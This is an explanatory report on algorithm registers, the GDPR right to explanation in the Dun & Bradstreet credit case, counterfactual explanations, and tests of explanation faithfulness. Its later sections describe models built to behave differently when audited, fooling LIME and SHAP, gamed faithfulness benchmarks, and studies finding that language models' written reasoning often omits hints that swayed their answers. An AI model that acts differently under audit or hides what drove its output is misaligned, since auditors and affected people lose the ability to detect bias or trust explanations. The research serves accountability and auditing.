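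Organisations are supposed to update their entries promptly after a substantive change, such as moving from a pilot to full use or training on new data, but they decide for themselves what counts as substantive. A House of Lords committee concluded in 2022 that a reliable register would need regular reviews of its entries and some penalty for missing or incomplete ones. An easier first step would be to have the responsible official confirm each entry every six months, and to publicly mark entries as unconfirmed if nobody does. Under that rule, the DARAT entry would have been marked unconfirmed long before researchers examined it.

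### The Dutch register and the EU database

The Netherlands has a public, searchable register that, like Britain's, uses one template for all kinds of algorithm. Entry is voluntary, according to Pi and colleagues, so a fraud-detection system appears there only if the agency was willing to disclose it. If none is listed, readers can't tell whether the agency has no such system or chose not to list it. Agencies have the most reason to leave out their most controversial systems.

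Article 71 of the EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or education. Pi and colleagues pointed out that Europe had no register of private-sector AI when they wrote, and the database could fill that gap. They think it may improve understanding of how companies across the economy use AI, depending on how the EU implements it. Under Article 49, entries for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section that the public can't see, although a person wrongly flagged at a border may need information more than someone turned down for a job.

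### Transparency theatre

Critics call many registers "transparency theatre", meaning that they appear open without helping anyone understand a system or hold its operator to account. Pi and colleagues trace the charge to work that includes *Dutch comfort* (2022), Cath and Jansen's study of municipal registers. Entries are often too general for anyone to assess or challenge a decision, and some critics call registers futile. Registers may also do harm by reassuring people without good reason. The Chinese filing number carries this risk. For an ordinary algorithm, it mainly shows that the company completed the paperwork, but a user who sees it displayed in an app could easily take it as a sign that the app is safe. Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms* described a batch of new entries as approvals.

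Pi and colleagues reply that critics who look only at the published entries overlook what a register does besides informing the public, though they don't claim that any register works well. In China, officials can also use the register to keep a generative model off the market until its developer has satisfied them. Their point is right about China, but it doesn't answer the critics' complaint that the public can't see what is going on. People outside the CAC don't know what standard a model had to meet, so they can't judge whether passing it should reassure them. The reply doesn't apply in Britain, because a department there can use a tool without registering it.

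Their other reply is that even poor entries together give a useful picture of an industry. On the Chinese list, 76% of entities have entered only one algorithm. Tencent has the most, with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. DeepSeek first appeared in June 2024, seven months before it launched the model that made it famous. A regulator or researcher could hardly have assembled this information as easily any other way.

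Pi and colleagues infer that a few established firms lead the industry. This is very likely true, but the number of entries doesn't show it, because the five companies with the most entries account for less than 2% of the total. An app with hundreds of millions of users may have one entry, and so may an app with fifty users. DeepSeek had only two, and nobody reading the June 2024 list could have told from its entry that it would matter more than the companies listed around it. The register would be far more informative if it included each service's approximate number of users, which companies already give the CAC.

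Local governments also have reasons to inflate the totals. Shenzhen pays companies to file, and the Beijing Municipal Government boasts in *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) that the city has more than 200 filed models, 30% of the country's total. Some of the growth in filings will therefore reflect subsidies and civic prestige rather than new technology.

The critics are right about entries like Weibo's, but their charge does not fit every register equally well. One way to judge an entry is by the mistakes or broken promises it could help a reader discover. A reader could discover none from Weibo's formula. Douyin's entry contains one claim that an outsider could partly test. The British entry, though out of date, does best because it names the risk factors and included a statement that an impact assessment would follow, which allowed Pi and colleagues to point out that the assessment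 was missing.

A register would be more useful if other records referred to it. Pi and colleagues mention proposals to connect registers with incident reports, so that investigators can trace a harm to the system that caused it. China already has part of what this requires, since apps must display the filing or registration number. If a filed model began recommending unsafe storage times for cooked rice, the CAC could use those numbers to find the other apps that rely on it and warn their operators. It could also publish the incident next to the model's entry, where companies choosing a supplier would see it.

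## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

A register entry describes how a system works in general, so it can't give an applicant the reasons for a particular refusal. The most detailed ruling on what an explanation rule requires comes from the Austrian dispute over Dun & Bradstreet's credit check.

### A ten-euro phone contract

A customer known in the court papers as CK wanted to take out or extend a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk.

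CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". People can request this information under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it did not have to give her any more information.

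The company had given CK a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data about her had counted equally towards it. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was too little. The ruling became final, but the company gave CK nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already complied, so CK went back to court.

The Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the explanation contradicted the decision. The information CK had received showed very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert to work out what she needed in order to understand the result. The expert's list had four items:

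- the personal data the company had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the company had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data earn the same value

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer. Advocate General Richard de la Tour's advisory opinion on the case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2024), reports that the expert asked for at least 25 comparable profiles from about the same time. CK could then have seen whether the same rule had produced them all.

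The Vienna court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the GDPR entitled CK to this much. The EU court answered on February 27, 2025, more than five years after she first won.

### What counts as meaningful information

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents have different meanings in different translations of the GDPR. The Dutch word means "useful" and the Polish word means "important", while the English and German words suggest information that is both intelligible and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary.

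The Court then considered why people need the information. When a company makes certain decisions entirely by computer, Article 22(3) lets the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but they can't do this effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. Scholars had disputed this for years. In a 2017 article, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR contained no such right, partly because the word "explanation" appears only in its non-binding preamble.

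The company must therefore explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person must understand how the company used those data.

A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough by itself, because most people could not follow either. A company also can't use its system's complexity as an excuse. But the Court did not forbid companies to disclose formulas, and a customer with a lawyer or a numerate friend might find one very useful alongside a plain explanation.

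The Court suggested that the company could comply by stating the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, if the Vienna court found that sufficient. The Court offered this only as an option, although the blog commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) presents it as a required part of every explanation.

CK can use her general right of access to see the profile behind the refusal and check whether its data are correct. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain why that profile differed from the result it had sent her. The company would break the law if it explained a procedure it did not apply, but the Court did not give CK a direct right to the 25 comparison profiles that might reveal this. One customer's letter is usually not enough to test an explanation's faithfulness, meaning whether it describes what actually produced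 the result.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 covers decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A credit agency can object that it only supplies a score, and that the bank or phone company decides whether to refuse the applicant.

The German credit agency SCHUFA made this argument after a bank refused a woman a loan, but the Court of Justice rejected it in December 2023. As Richard de la Tour summarises the ruling, an agency's automated estimate of someone's ability to pay is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. Otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not, because it would not know how the agency had calculated it. The law firm Arthur Cox points out in *How much information needs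 to be provided to data subjects* that the SCHUFA ruling left open how much the agency has to explain, the question CK's case answered.

"Draws strongly" clearly covers a phone company that refuses everyone who scores below a cut-off. It probably does not cover a loan officer who reads the score alongside payslips and often departs from it. Companies whose employees approve whatever the computer recommends fall between these two cases.

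A Dutch court considered such a case after Uber's software flagged four drivers for suspected fraud and Uber deactivated their accounts. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports that for three of them the court found no proof of meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. A company that wants to stay outside Article 22 should expect to show that it heard the affected person's side and that its reviewers had such information and authority, ideally with records of cases in which they overruled the software.

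### Weighing trade secrets

Austrian law excluded access, as a rule, wherever it would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion, because the interests must be weighed in each case. A company that considers part of an explanation secret must hand that part to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it, if any, the customer may see. Protecting secrets can limit an explanation, but it should not leave the customer with no information.

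This stops a company from judging its own secrecy claim, but the customer's position is still weak. CK can't easily argue about a document she hasn't seen, and the Vienna court had warned that showing secrets only to judges might make it impossible for her to check the explanation or contest the decision. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* calls the ruling a first step, since consumers still can't obtain the weights directly. Few people would go to court over €10 a month, so much depends on whether authorities are willing to examine secrecy claims without a lawsuit.

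The judgment does not prescribe how to do the weighing. A sensible authority would go through the explanation item by item, asking whether the customer needs the item to contest the decision and whether a competitor could copy anything valuable from it. It is easy to justify disclosing a customer's recorded income and missed payments, because she needs them to spot mistakes and a competitor learns nothing from them. Whether to disclose the exact weights is harder to decide.

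### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR's provisions on explanations have not changed since the judgment, but they may soon. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending them in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, talks between the institutions must wait until Parliament has a position. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament's position in February 2027.

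One proposal would let companies refuse some access requests that people make for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. In 2023 drivers for Uber and its competitor Ola used such requests to make the companies disclose how some of their automated systems treated drivers. Turki reports that researchers for the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including these, and concluded that workers would find it harder to get similar results. The institute represents workers' interests, but its reasoning is plausible for employment disputes. Someone like CK should be safer, because the GDPR itself gives people the right to contest an automated decision.

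The member states seem to prefer a narrower version. Their May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), focuses on abusive requests and would have the company demonstrate the abuse. Its examples include a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit.

The other proposal concerns when a company may automate a decision. Article 22 allows automation if it is necessary for a contract. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against necessity, but under the proposal it would no longer be enough to disprove it. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the European digital rights group EDRi, welcomed an early draft from the member states that dropped this change, but the May draft brought back something similar. EDRi (2026) warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, in which case more people would need explanations.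 The proposal would keep people's rights to ask for human intervention and to contest the result.

### Other laws that require reasons

Several other laws also give people reasons for decisions, but they differ in what triggers the duty and in how much the person learns.

| Rule | Trigger | What the person gets | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied, in intelligible form | On request, normally within a month |
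| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, which the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, with no set deadline |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit or similar adverse action, whether a person or a computer decided | The specific principal reasons | Generally within 30 days, either directly or through notice of a right to ask |
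| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | An automated decision with a major influence on someone's rights and interests | An explanation, with no set content | On request |
| China's 2022 algorithm provisions, Article 17 | Use of an algorithm with a major influence on users' rights and interests | An explanation "in accordance with the law", with no set content | Not specified |

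Article 86 of the AI Act fills a gap in the GDPR by also covering decisions that a human makes with an AI system's help. If a loan officer seriously considers an AI credit score and then refuses the loan, the applicant may have no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR but can still ask what part the score played. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so CK would still rely on the GDPR. The business using the system must give the explanation, but it may not know how its supplier calculated the score. The SCHUFA ruling dealt with that problem under the GDPR, but Article 86 has no equivalent solution.

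The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 86. An amendment has been in force since July 27, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems in fields such as credit and employment to December 2, 2027, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. But Article 86 is in the Act's chapter on monitoring and enforcement, separate from the requirements for high-risk systems, and iubenda lists no new date for it. The right to an explanation has therefore probably applied since August. A lender could argue that a right concerning high-risk systems has little effect until the rules defining them apply. Until a court decides, businesses would be wise to answer requests for explanations.

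The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states were due to apply from November 20, 2026, gives borrowers further rights. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for a clear explanation, give their point of view and request a review. This condition is much easier to meet than one that requires a decision to be based solely on automated processing. The directive covers loans and other credit, so it probably would not have helped with an ordinary phone contract.

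American law has the simplest test for when an explanation is required. A lender that refuses credit must give reasons however it made the decision, so nobody has to prove what the computer did. But the reasons can be very brief. Under the official commentary on the rules, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, though it can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and give any score it used, along with the key factors behind the score. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

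China's two rules let the company decide almost entirely what an explanation contains. The Personal Information Protection Law is stronger because people can also refuse decisions made solely by automated means and can sue a company that rejects their request. The other rule, Article 17, relies on other law for what an explanation must contain. A user who loses an account because of an algorithm could ask for reasons under either rule, but would have little legal basis to object if the company replied only that the system had detected a risk.

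### One refusal with two main reasons

The American rule asks for the principal reasons for a decision, as if a decision came with its reasons already in order. A small example shows why it does not. Suppose a phone company accepts anyone with at least 650 points under this formula:

> score = 600 + 2 × income (in thousands of euros) − 40 × missed payments + 3 × years at address

An applicant earns €30,000, has two missed payments on her record and has lived at her address for five years. She scores 600 + 60 − 80 + 15 = 595, so the company refuses her. To say which fact lowered her score the most, the company has to compare her with a reference applicant. The table uses two imaginary ones.

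| | Applicant | First reference | Second reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €45,000 | €80,000 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Years at address | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Score | 595 | 705 | 735 |
| Applicant's shortfall from income | | 30 | 100 |
| Applicant's shortfall from missed payments | | 80 | 40 |

The main reason for refusing the applicant is her missed payments when she is compared with the first reference applicant, and her income when she is compared with the second. Her record, the formula and the decision are the same in both comparisons, but the first explanation suggests that she should pay her bills on time and the second that she should earn more.

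American lenders have to choose which group to compare an applicant with. The official commentary accepts comparisons with both the average applicant who scored at or just above the pass mark and the average of all applicants. These groups can differ enough to change the order of the reasons. With three facts in the formula, the applicant would probably see both reasons anyway. With fifty, the choice of group could determine which four appear in the letter. A drafter who wants notices to be comparable should specify the reference group, or at least require each company to name the one it used.

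### A notice that would satisfy the Court

The company can avoid this problem by explaining what would have changed the result, which doesn't require a reference applicant. The applicant would have scored 675 and passed if she had no missed payments on her record. With one missed payment, she would have scored 635 and failed. With both missed payments still on her record, she would have needed either an income of €57,500 or more than 23 years at her address.

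The notice below uses them. The dates and the company's procedures are imaginary.

> We refused your application for a phone contract on March 3. A computer made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The refusal does not affect any contract you already have with us. The computer gave you 595 points, and applicants need 650. It used three facts about you. We recorded your yearly income as €30,000, and a higher income adds points. You missed two payments, on May 4 and June 4 last year, and each one removes 40 points. You have lived at your current address for five years, and more years add points. We would have accepted you if you had missed no payments, but one missed payment would still have led to a refusal. With two, you would have needed an income of €57,500, or 23 years and 4 months at your address. We delete an overdue bill from our records 12 months after you pay it. If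 any of these facts is wrong, or if there is something else we should know, please write to us. An employee who can reverse the decision will read your letter and reply within 14 days.

This notice contains what the judgment requires, though only a court could confirm that it complies. The applicant can see which of her data the company used, how it used them, and how different data would have changed the result. She can check every fact against her own papers. The notice also shows that if she did make the June payment on time, correcting that error alone would not be enough for her to pass, so she would have to give the employee another reason to accept her.

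The paragraph about deletion matters because "if you had missed no payments" is easy to mistake for advice, but it describes a past in which she had paid every bill on time. Paying both bills tomorrow would not give her 675 points until the company removed the missed payments from its records.

A company with a valuable formula would object to this notice, with some reason, because a competitor who knew the formula's general form could recover all of it from this one letter. The 55 points she lacked correspond to €27,500 of income, or to 18 years and 4 months at her address, so each thousand euros is worth two points and each year is worth three. The letter states the 40 points for a missed payment, and the starting 600 can then be calculated.

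An authority could protect most of this by letting the company leave out the points and round the income to "about €58,000". The applicant would lose very little of what she needs to respond. For a model with hundreds of inputs, a single notice would reveal much less, so the claim to secrecy would be weaker.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have changed a decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the case for this approach in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and see what they could change to get a better result. A counterfactual can do all three without revealing how the model works. A company only has to run the model on altered versions of the applicant's data, so the method is practical even for systems that nobody can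 summarise in a formula.

There are usually many counterfactuals, and Wachter and colleagues proposed looking for the closest. If *x* is the applicant's data and *f* is the model, the company searches for altered data *x′* that make this quantity as small as possible:

> λ × (f(x′) − target score)² + distance between x and x′

The first part penalises missing the target, and the second penalises large changes to the person's data. The company raises λ until the result for the altered data is close enough to the target.

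Wachter and colleagues suggest comparing euros with missed payments by dividing each change by how much that fact typically varies between people. They measure this variation by the median absolute deviation, the distance from the median within which half of people fall. Suppose the deviation is €10,000 for income and one for missed payments, and only one fact may change. Removing two missed payments is then a distance of 2, and raising income by €27,500 is a distance of 2.75, so the company would mention the payments. If incomes were more spread out, with a deviation of €20,000, the same rise in income would be a distance of 1.375, and the company would mention income instead.

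The choice of comparison group therefore matters here too, because picking the closest counterfactual depends on other applicants, even though the counterfactuals themselves do not. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, and the notice above does so for each fact the formula uses.

Counterfactuals can also mislead people about what to do next. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan pointed out in 2020 that changing one fact in real life often changes others. Suppose the applicant moves to another city for a job paying €57,500. Her years at her address fall to zero, she loses 15 points, and the company refuses her again with a score of 635. The statement in her notice was true, but it assumed that nothing else in her application would change.

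A more serious objection is that a true counterfactual can hide an unfair rule. Suppose the company secretly deducts 60 points from the score of everyone in one poor district. A resident earns €55,000, has one missed payment and has lived there for five years. He would score 685 under the ordinary formula, but the deduction leaves him with 625. The company writes that it would have accepted him with no missed payments. This is correct, since he would then have scored 665. But an otherwise identical applicant across the district boundary would be accepted despite one missed payment. The resident will probably pay his bill and blame himself, even though he has good grounds to complain.

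Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that each counterfactual shows only some of what the model depends on. If a counterfactual changes someone's race and the decision changes with it, that is evidence that race affected the decision. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant.

A drafter can make this kind of concealment harder. The judgment already requires the company to explain which personal data it used, but listing only "address" would be misleading if the company used both the district and the length of residence. The rule should require the company to list each use separately and explain how changing each fact would have affected the decision, even if the applicant can't reasonably change it. The resident's letter would then have to state that the company would have accepted him if he had lived in another district, and he could show that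 statement to a regulator.

Even letters like that would not expose every unfair rule. The ordinary formula gives three points for each year at an address, which disadvantages people who move often, such as renters and recent immigrants. A regulator therefore needs the power to demand refusal rates for these groups, whatever the company writes to each customer.

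## Testing whether an explanation is true

The imaginary notice to the phone customer was easy to check because the formula behind it had only three terms. A company whose model has hundreds of inputs needs some method to pick out the reasons, and its letter may give a sensible-sounding explanation based on facts that had little to do with the refusal.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's faithfulness (whether it describes what produced the output) from its plausibility (how convincing people find it). They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that someone will reoffend. People can't judge faithfulness just by reading an explanation, because they would have to know already how the model worked, in which case they wouldn't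 need the explanation.

Checking whether an explanation helps people make better decisions also doesn't show whether it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this tool because highlighted punctuation would lead them to reject wrong answers, but the highlights wouldn't show what the model had used.

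Some laws already require explanations to be faithful, though they don't use that word. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that, under the official commentary on American credit law, a lender's reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". To enforce that, a regulator needs a way to compare the stated reasons with the model.

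### The basic test

A tester changes the facts the explanation names to see whether the output changes, then changes the facts it leaves out to see whether the output stays the same. Suppose a model gives a patient a 90% chance of having flu, and the explanation names fever and headache. The tester replaces those two symptoms with normal values. If the chance drops to 20%, the symptoms mattered. The tester then restores them and replaces everything else, such as the patient's age and cough. If the chance stays near 90%, the explanation left out nothing important.

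Researchers call the drop in the first step comprehensiveness and the drop in the second sufficiency. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score and a sufficiency score near zero.

These measures can conflict. Suppose the model predicts flu for anyone who has a fever or lives with an infected person, and both are true of this patient. An explanation that names only the fever gets a perfect score on sufficiency, because the fever alone would produce the same prediction. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because the model would still predict flu without the fever.

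Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures and a third can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They think the word "faithful" doesn't specify what an explanation claims. For this patient, "the fever was enough for the model to predict flu" is true, but "without the fever, the model would not have predicted flu" is false. Someone who suspects a faulty thermometer needs to know whether the second claim is true. Shanklin's team therefore wants evaluators to choose a test that fits the explanation's purpose and to justify the choice.

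The test can also mislead if the changes produce an impossible record, such as a newborn with a forty-year smoking history. The training data included no such patients, so the model's output may jump just because the record is strange. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of explanation methods, cites evidence that this effect alone can make an explanation look faithful. Testers can reduce the problem by substituting realistic combinations of values, but a program that generates those combinations also needs checking.

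### How LIME and SHAP build an explanation

LIME and SHAP are two of the most popular methods for producing post-hoc explanations. Both can work by running the model on altered inputs, without looking inside it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words in an email or patches of a photograph.
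2. Make many altered copies of the input, each with some parts removed at random.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
5. Find a simple formula, using only a few of the parts, that predicts the recorded outputs as closely as possible.

The last step looks for the formula that makes this total as small as possible:

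> sum over all copies of: closeness to the original × (model's output − formula's output)²

A LIME explanation consists of the parts in the formula and their weights. Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program was right 94% of the time, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the program's reliance on such words.

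LIME can't give a faithful explanation if the model behaves too irregularly around the input for any simple formula to match it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that LIME can estimate how well its formula fits the altered copies of the input and show the estimate to the user. This takes almost no extra computation, since LIME has already made the copies.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowing a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from a reference output, such as the average, then introduces the facts about a person one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. Because a fact's effect can depend on which facts came before it, SHAP averages over every possible order. The shares always add up to the difference between the person's output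 and the reference. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of dividing the credit that has this property, gives a missing fact no credit, and never reduces a fact's credit when the model changes to give that fact more effect.

An example from Shanklin's team shows what this guarantee leaves out. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to a loan applicant's risk, but neither adds any alone. SHAP gives all 4 points to whichever of the two it introduces second, so each averages 2. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. A letter with room for two reasons would therefore name the late payments and the recent applications.

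Changing those two facts would lower the risk by 5.5 points. Changing the late payments and the heavy use of credit would lower it by 7, because removing either half of the pair removes all 4 points. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, correcting that error alone would help more than correcting either fact in the letter, but the applicant would have no reason to check that record.

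Ranking facts by their separate effects would not always work better than SHAP. If a penalty applies when either of two facts is bad, and both are bad, changing only one leaves the penalty in place. Each fact would therefore show no effect, whereas SHAP would divide the penalty between them.

SHAP is also slow to compute exactly. Twenty facts form more than a million combinations, so programs usually approximate the result, often by treating the facts as independent. When age and years of employment rise together in the data, this can mean running the model on a 20-year-old with thirty years' experience.

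### Explanations that disagree or deceive

By the early 2020s, many data scientists had noticed that explanation methods could give different reasons for the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods, and 21 had seen explanations disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. In a further survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses showed people either choosing between explanations by arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing what to do.

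Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey point out that two methods may use different reference cases or treat missing facts differently, and so answer different questions. They suggest comparing these settings, and checking how much error comes from approximation, before concluding that the methods truly conflict. This is sensible advice for a researcher, but because explanations depend on these settings, a company can choose the ones that produce the most convenient reasons.

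A company can go further and build a model to deceive the explanation method. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, published at a conference in 2020. They noticed that the altered copies look unlike real records, so a program can learn to tell them apart. They combined a biased model with a harmless one:

> output = biased model's answer, if the record looks real; otherwise, harmless model's answer

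The combined model uses the biased model for decisions about real people, while LIME and SHAP mostly receive outputs from the harmless one. In the experiments, the biased model decided by race or gender alone, and the harmless model used an unrelated fact as a decoy. The table shows how often the decoy replaced race or gender as the main reason in the explanations, and how often a combined model built to fool SHAP still made the biased decision on real records.

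| Records | Biased model used | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Biased decision kept (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,994 American communities | Racial make-up | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The versions built to fool LIME still made the biased decision every time. SHAP was harder to fool when the harmless model used two decoys, but the attack still succeeded in 67% of cases for the defendants and 71% for the communities. An auditor who saw only the explanations would have passed models that treated people differently because of their race.

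Faithfulness scores can be manipulated in the same way. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) used a component that detects which words a tester has removed. On one set of texts, the comprehensiveness score of explanations made of random words rose from 0.05 to 0.65, while the model's accuracy score stayed at 58.2.

Work from 2025 and 2026 adds detail to these findings without overturning them. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found LIME and SHAP so much less stable than another method, DeepLIFT, that it left both out of its main analysis. A stable method can still be unfaithful, since one that always named the same wrong fact would be perfectly stable. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that faithfulness varied with the data. Explanations failed its main test 6% of the time for models of Californian house prices, but 20% to 26% of the time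 for models of wine quality, which use 11 closely related chemical measurements. A company therefore can't assume that a method that did well on somebody else's data will do well on its own.

Attacks have also become more selective. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 technique that makes LIME draw one set of altered copies for auditors and another for the people affected. The review also cites a 2022 proof that a company can hide unfairness even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations without inspecting the model.

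One proposed remedy is to audit stability and faithfulness together. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) measures both on the same model and data, then combines them into a single "Trust Score". Measuring both makes sense, but a regulator should ask for the separate results, because high stability could hide low faithfulness in the combined score.

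### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid most of these problems by not using black box models for serious decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that a separate explanation must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If the explanation is wrong a tenth of the time and nobody knows when, she sees no reason to trust it or the model.

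Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 items of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a program called CORELS found a model that predicted about as well with these rules:

- Predict an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
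- Otherwise, predict an arrest if the person has more than three prior offences.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

A defendant can check these rules in a minute. But if a form has 130 items, and each independently has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake. Rudin reports that such errors have affected bail decisions.

The rules also show that a readable model can be unfair. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record gets the same prediction as someone with five prior offences, while a 19-year-old woman with no record does not. But the man's lawyer can see this at once and challenge it without hiring an expert to examine the model.

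Rudin says that simpler models are often as accurate as complex ones on data that comes in tables with meaningful columns, though many people assume otherwise. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The team improved their predictions far more by understanding the results, which let them find and correct faults in the data.

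She suggests two rules. The stronger would forbid using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The weaker would make anyone introducing a black box report how accurate readable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems easier to enforce, but a company that wants to sell its black box has little reason to build a good alternative. A regulator could address this by letting outsiders submit readable models to be tested on the same data.

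Jacovi and Goldberg object that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Researchers once treated attention, a record of which words a language model gives weight to, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on this. The objection is weaker against a model that consists entirely of four short rules.

A more serious limit is that nobody has built a readable model that can do what a large language model does. Four rules may be enough to sort defendants, but not to summarise a witness statement or answer a question about a contract. Rudin wrote that she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, but her examples predate today's language models and mostly involve images and tabular data.

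Legislators can still apply her argument to part of a system. A language model could read an applicant's documents and extract the income and employment dates, and a readable formula could then make the decision. The applicant could check both the extracted facts and the formula. This won't work for tasks such as judging an essay's quality, where there is no short list of facts to extract.

### What a language model writes about its reasoning

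Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers at Anthropic tested in 2025 how faithfully this reasoning explains the answer. They asked a model multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that an expert favours a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so faithful reasoning should mention the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the reasoning did so only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning.

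Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. In 69.7% of these, Claude Sonnet 4, acting as a judge, found that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. A second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6%. The table shows five of the models, along with a rougher count of how often hint-related words appeared in the reasoning and in the final answer.

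| Model | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgment | Acknowledged, by second method | Hint words in reasoning | Hint words in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
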